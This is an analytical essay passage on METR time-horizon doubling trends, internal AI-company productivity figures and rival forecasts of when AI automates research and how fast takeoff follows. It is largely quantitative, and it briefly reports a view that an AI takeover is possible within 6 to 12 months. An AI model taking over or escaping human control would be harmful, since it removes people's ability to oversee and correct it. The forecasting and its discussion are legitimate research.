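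Anthropic may also be far ahead, in which case records from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. Naam replies that he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls this lack of detail irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. METR saw much more inside Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence.

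Better models at Anthropic could not plausibly explain a gap this large. A factor of 33 would take about 18 months of progress at the recent pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models in METR's chart were only about three weeks ahead of its public ones. Anthropic might still get more out of similar models, for example through better tools or more practice, and nobody outside the company can check that.

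### From a benchmark trend to a feedback loop

The internal figures weaken the inference from faster benchmark growth to a feedback loop, especially for late 2025. The best public model then had a horizon of about five hours. If its horizon on real research tasks was about 12 times shorter, as OpenAI's 50% figures suggest, it would have finished half of the research tasks that take people 25 minutes. Such an agent could help with small chores, but it could hardly have doubled the pace of research.

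The figures also make a loop more plausible in the second half of 2026. Unassisted success on tasks of several hours rose quickly this year, and researchers using these agents report real help from them. The internal 50% horizon still seems to double more slowly than METR's, so the boost to research would grow more slowly than the chart implies. A further fall in METR's doubling time would be weak evidence of a loop unless the internal horizons also started doubling faster.

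Companies could measure the loop more directly. OpenAI has renewed a proposal that AI developers publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, and Naam wants them to compete on transparency. But the indicators published so far aren't comparable. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, weighting tasks by human working time. "Leading" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. OpenAI's figure is that agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers chose to delegate without help. If researchers delegated a third of their work, agents would complete only about 15% of the total without help.

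OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If each company used a common list like this and reported the share of human working time spent in each phase, and how much of the work agents complete unaided, readers could see whether AI was moving beyond coding into the decisions that set the direction of research.

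Usefulness also depends on cost, because a company has to choose between paying for agents, staff and computing power. A test could give people and agents the same budget to improve a training algorithm, then find the level of spending above which people achieve more. Agents often make quick early gains and then stall, so this level would indicate how much progress they can make on a real research problem, which a pass-or-fail score on a fixed task cannot.

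## What would further shortening say about the speed of takeoff?

If the doubling time keeps shrinking, AI will manage year-long tasks sooner, but this would reveal little about how long takeoff will last. Horizons can rise without limit once AI handles coding projects of any length, which is roughly when takeoff would begin. Even the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects a fast takeoff, no longer relies mainly on horizons. In November 2026 it forecast that AI will outperform human researchers in 2027, mostly because of how much AI already seems to speed up research at Anthropic. Forecasters who expect a slower takeoff point to limits on computing power and to research that needs judgment.

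### Four paths to a year-long task

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the best public model's horizon at 27 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 74 times as long, so the horizon has to double another 6.2 times (log₂ 74). If the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction d less time than the one before, n doublings take this many months:

T · (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

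With T = 3.6, d = 0.1 and n = 6.2, the answer is 36 × (1 − 0.52), or about 17 months.

| Doubling time | Time to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Back to 7 months | 43 months | Mid-2030 |
| Stays at 3.6 months | 22 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 3.6 months, then 10% less each time | 17 months | Spring 2028 |
| 3.6 months, then 20% less each time | 13 to 14 months | Around the start of 2028 |

A return to the old pace would delay the year-long horizon by 21 months, while even the fastest path would bring it forward by only nine. So the date depends more on whether the recent pace lasts than on whether it speeds up further.

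The dates also depend on the starting horizon. If the true horizon was half of METR's figure, every path needs one more doubling, which adds 3.6 months at the constant pace. Using estimates from real research work makes a larger difference. OpenAI's internal records imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months. At that rate, its agents would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030, later than on any path in the table.

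In the two shrinking cases, the doublings again add up to a finite time, T/d, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in November 2029 for 10% shrinkage and in May 2028 for 20%. No company could follow the formula that far, because developers need months to train a new model and the twentieth doubling on the 20% path would take less than two days.

Even an agent no better than a good human professional would have an infinite time horizon if it succeeded half the time on tasks of every length. The horizon compares AI with people, so it stops being useful once length no longer makes tasks harder for AI than for people.

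### How long before the data could decide?

The next table shows the horizon on each path, in hours.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to 7 months | 49 | 89 | 160 |
| Stays at 3.6 months | 86 | 270 | 860 |
| 10% less each time | 90 | 390 | 2,600 |
| 20% less each time | 95 | 820 | Infinite |

After a year, 10% shrinkage puts the horizon at about 1.4 times the constant trend, which is within METR's usual factor-of-two error for a single model. The gap reaches a factor of two after about 15 months, in early 2028. With 20% shrinkage, the horizon is three times the trend after a year. That would normally be noticeable, but the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its main estimate.

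Fitting a line through many models reduces this noise, but the result still depends on the test suite. With 10% shrinkage, the average doubling time over the year would be 3.1 months. METR's two suites gave 2.9 and 3.6 months for models since 2024, so switching to a new suite could easily hide the change or produce a similar one. METR also has few tasks long enough to measure a horizon of 400 hours.

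A slowdown would be easier to see. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon after a year would be a third of its value under the constant trend. By late 2027, METR's chart could probably show a return to the old pace or a very rapid acceleration, but not a mild one.

### How horizons set the AI Futures Project's forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later.

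The project's forecasts start from a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict when it will arrive, the forecasters estimated the current time horizon and doubling time, chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and judged whether later doublings would take less effective compute than earlier ones. From these they calculated the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, then used a simulation to estimate when a company would have that much.

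The results were sensitive to how much AI helps before it fully automates coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project's December revision, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point.

The faster doubling then moved the forecast dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited the faster trend on TH1.1 and new models that had kept up the pace since 2024. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

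A calculation with constant doubling times shows what each change did. It starts from the 70-minute 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.3 | Late 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.3 | Early 2030 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 10.7 | Autumn 2029 |

The doubling time had about three times as much effect as the lower requirement. Kokotajlo's actual median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is more than a year before the date in the last row. He was therefore already assuming that growth would speed up, through easier doublings, AI help with research or both. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

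### Why the project moved to coding speed-up

By August 2026, the project preferred a different starting point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two serious weaknesses of time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how strongly the trend should bend upwards, and different answers give very different dates.

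Their preferred measure is the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they track the speed-up minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. If U₀ is the speed-up today, U₁ is the speed-up at full coding automation, and D is the doubling time of the gain, the time left is

D · log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts full automation in May 2028.

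The required speed-up matters less here than the required horizon did before. If it were 32, the median in the project's full model, the date would move by only three and a half months. The estimate of the present speed-up is the weakest part of the calculation. METR's second trial of programmers found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR considered these too low. Starting from 1.2 in August 2026, the same formula gives mid-2029, and starting from 1.04 it gives spring 2030.

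The doubling time depends heavily on Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up. In the company's surveys, that speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower.

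As a third method, the project extended the growth of AI companies' revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for each of them, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed. The three forecasters still disagreed widely about the Automated Coder:

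| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, with no deliberate slowdown.

### The start of takeoff and its length

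In these forecasts, the doubling time helped determine when takeoff starts. How long takeoff lasts depends on other quantities, including research taste (the ability to choose experiments worth running), the growth of computing power, and how quickly research gets harder.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. The August model made very fast takeoffs less likely because it counts the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it benefits from better algorithms. Halstead worried about delays that no model includes, so in a quarter of his simulations he made takeoff last at least six months. But the model leaves out the possibility of AI designing and producing better chips, which would shorten the longest takeoffs.

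METR's chart doesn't show any of these quantities. Two companies could have the same doubling time and very different takeoffs if one had much more computing power or an AI with much better taste.

### How fast events have moved compared with AI 2027

AI 2027 made predictions specific enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and their August update gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them.

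The scenario, published in April 2025, had takeoff running through 2027, from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from about 32 to 49 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from mid-2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies' staff and training compute to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this moved the 65% estimate to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

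The individual measures varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%.

Measured by time horizons, progress is either on schedule or about a third slower than forecast, depending on which of the project's forecasts is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

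Ramez Naam's comparison with real work is much less favourable to the original scenario. He calculates that its horizons were 111 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success and 114 times longer than Google's. So the scenario could be roughly right about benchmarks and still greatly overstate what agents can do for researchers.

### The November forecast

The biggest change in the forecasts came from METR's work at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of a doubling in pace, and concluded that AI was speeding up model progress 1.7 times. This was five months ahead of AI 2027's schedule, although in February the same forecasters had graded AI's help with research as behind schedule.

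All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Previously, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

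They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

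A simplified calculation shows why the taste-based dates are so early. Kokotajlo estimates that AI's research taste improves by about three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between researchers. At twice that pace, an AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would be about three standard deviations better by March 2027, a level that about one researcher in 740 reaches.

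The last row deserves the most caution. The forecasters ran their model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of runs, in a model that had just failed a test. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

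The forecast also depends on AI making progress 1.7 times as fast. If the pace doubled and AI caused 44% of the increase, as Karthik Tadepalli's calculation implies, the speedup from AI is only about 1.3 times. It is also about 1.3 times if the pace rose 1.4-fold, as METR found across all developers, and AI caused 80% of the increase.

METR's horizons offer a rough check on the 2027 date. The best public model's 80% horizon is probably 4.5 to 7 hours. In April, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a one-year horizon. That is 8 to 9 doublings away, so horizons would have to double about every month and a half to reach it by the end of 2027. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would be 60 to 90 hours by then. For the 2027 date to hold, either the doubling time has to fall by more than half almost at once, or AI has to be able to replace human researchers with a much shorter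 horizon than he assumed.

### If computing power grows more slowly

Slower growth in computing power could lengthen the doubling time again. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better algorithms come from running more experiments. In their model, computing power limits research and labour does not. They combine this with the observation that horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive a simple rule:

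future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

The growth rates here are logarithmic. If computing power grows half as fast, horizons also grow half as fast, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 7.2 months. Including human researchers makes little difference, since horizon growth then falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

To test the idea, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons increased with training compute at a nearly constant rate across about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its computation. The gains flattened slightly for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence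 decisive.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending plans, in which computing power keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this projection, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Later milestones are delayed more, because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown.

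The dates are too late because they start from a seven-month doubling time. At 3.6 months, public models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027. Under the same rule, if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months until the start of 2028 and is 7.2 months afterwards, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in mid-2029. If it stayed at 3.6 months throughout, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in autumn 2028.

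The rule doesn't easily explain the original shortening, because the doubling time roughly halved although computing power probably didn't grow twice as fast. It also assumes that labour doesn't affect progress, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up AI development. It is best read as a forecast of progress without a strong feedback loop.

### Research that is hard to check

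Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. Going from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything may require data from other fields, which companies can collect only slowly. Faster progress at Anthropic gives people who already doubted that step no reason to change their minds.

He also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as METR's estimate requires. He calculates that if AI made each of them seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its AI models. In his model, the cuts that OpenAI's median researcher would accept to keep coding agents imply that AI makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

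Google DeepMind's recovery also supports his view. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it as a frontier developer, but its Gemini 4 models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind. DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models, though, so this is suggestive at most.

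ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, turns the doubt about judgment into numbers with a variant of the AI Futures Project's model. It separates two kinds of research taste. One is knowing which results from small experiments will hold up at full scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects real value, which is much harder to check and so harder to train.

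If both kinds improve by three standard deviations per year of progress, the model's date for AI that dominates top experts is June 2027. If the harder kind improves by only half a standard deviation, the date is February 2029. That 20-month difference comes from one assumption, which METR's horizons can't test because they cover tasks with checkable answers. The half-standard-deviation figure is a guess, so the result shows only that the date is sensitive to it.

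### What other forecasters expect

Ajeya Cotra's view is closer to a fast takeoff. She thinks that if the speed-up at Anthropic keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in that time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration can move such dates a lot. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

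Earlier forecasts were more cautious. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Even assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert gave a 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, and the median superforecaster gave 18%. Both groups thought that companies were unlikely to expand their computing power much faster, and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

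Those forecasters also said they would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected it by 2027. This suggests further progress on METR's chart would not have changed their minds much unless it extended to long, open-ended research. But they answered before METR's work at Anthropic, so their probabilities may be higher now.

### What each outcome would show

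If the doubling time keeps shrinking quickly and public models reach time horizons of about 800 hours by November 2027, that would fit the AI Futures Project's model, in which growth looks exponential for a while and then becomes faster than exponential as AI approaches full coding automation. It would also be evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that only computing power limits research, unless computing power had grown faster too. Tadepalli's objection would remain, since success on long coding tasks wouldn't show that AI could learn other fields without slow data collection. The trend also wouldn't prove that a feedback loop caused the speedup, because each doubling in task length may require fewer new skills than the last.

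If the doubling time stays near 3.6 months, the horizon will be about 270 hours in a year. That would at first be weak evidence about the speed of takeoff, because the compute-based forecast is consistent with a steady pace until about 2028, and the AI Futures Project also expects a period of steady growth. But the project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which leaves little time for steady growth. If the pace were still steady at the end of 2027 and no such AI existed, the slower forecasts would seem considerably more plausible.

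A return to a seven-month doubling time, which would put the horizon at about 90 hours in a year, would be the most informative result. If it happened in 2027, it would suggest that companies had used up the quick gains from expanding reinforcement learning. From 2028, slower growth in computing power would be a more likely cause. Either way, it would be hard to reconcile with AI nearly doubling the pace of progress, unless companies were keeping their best models private or had agreed to slow down. It still wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff later, because the feedback loop might not become strong until AI can do the parts of research that people do now.
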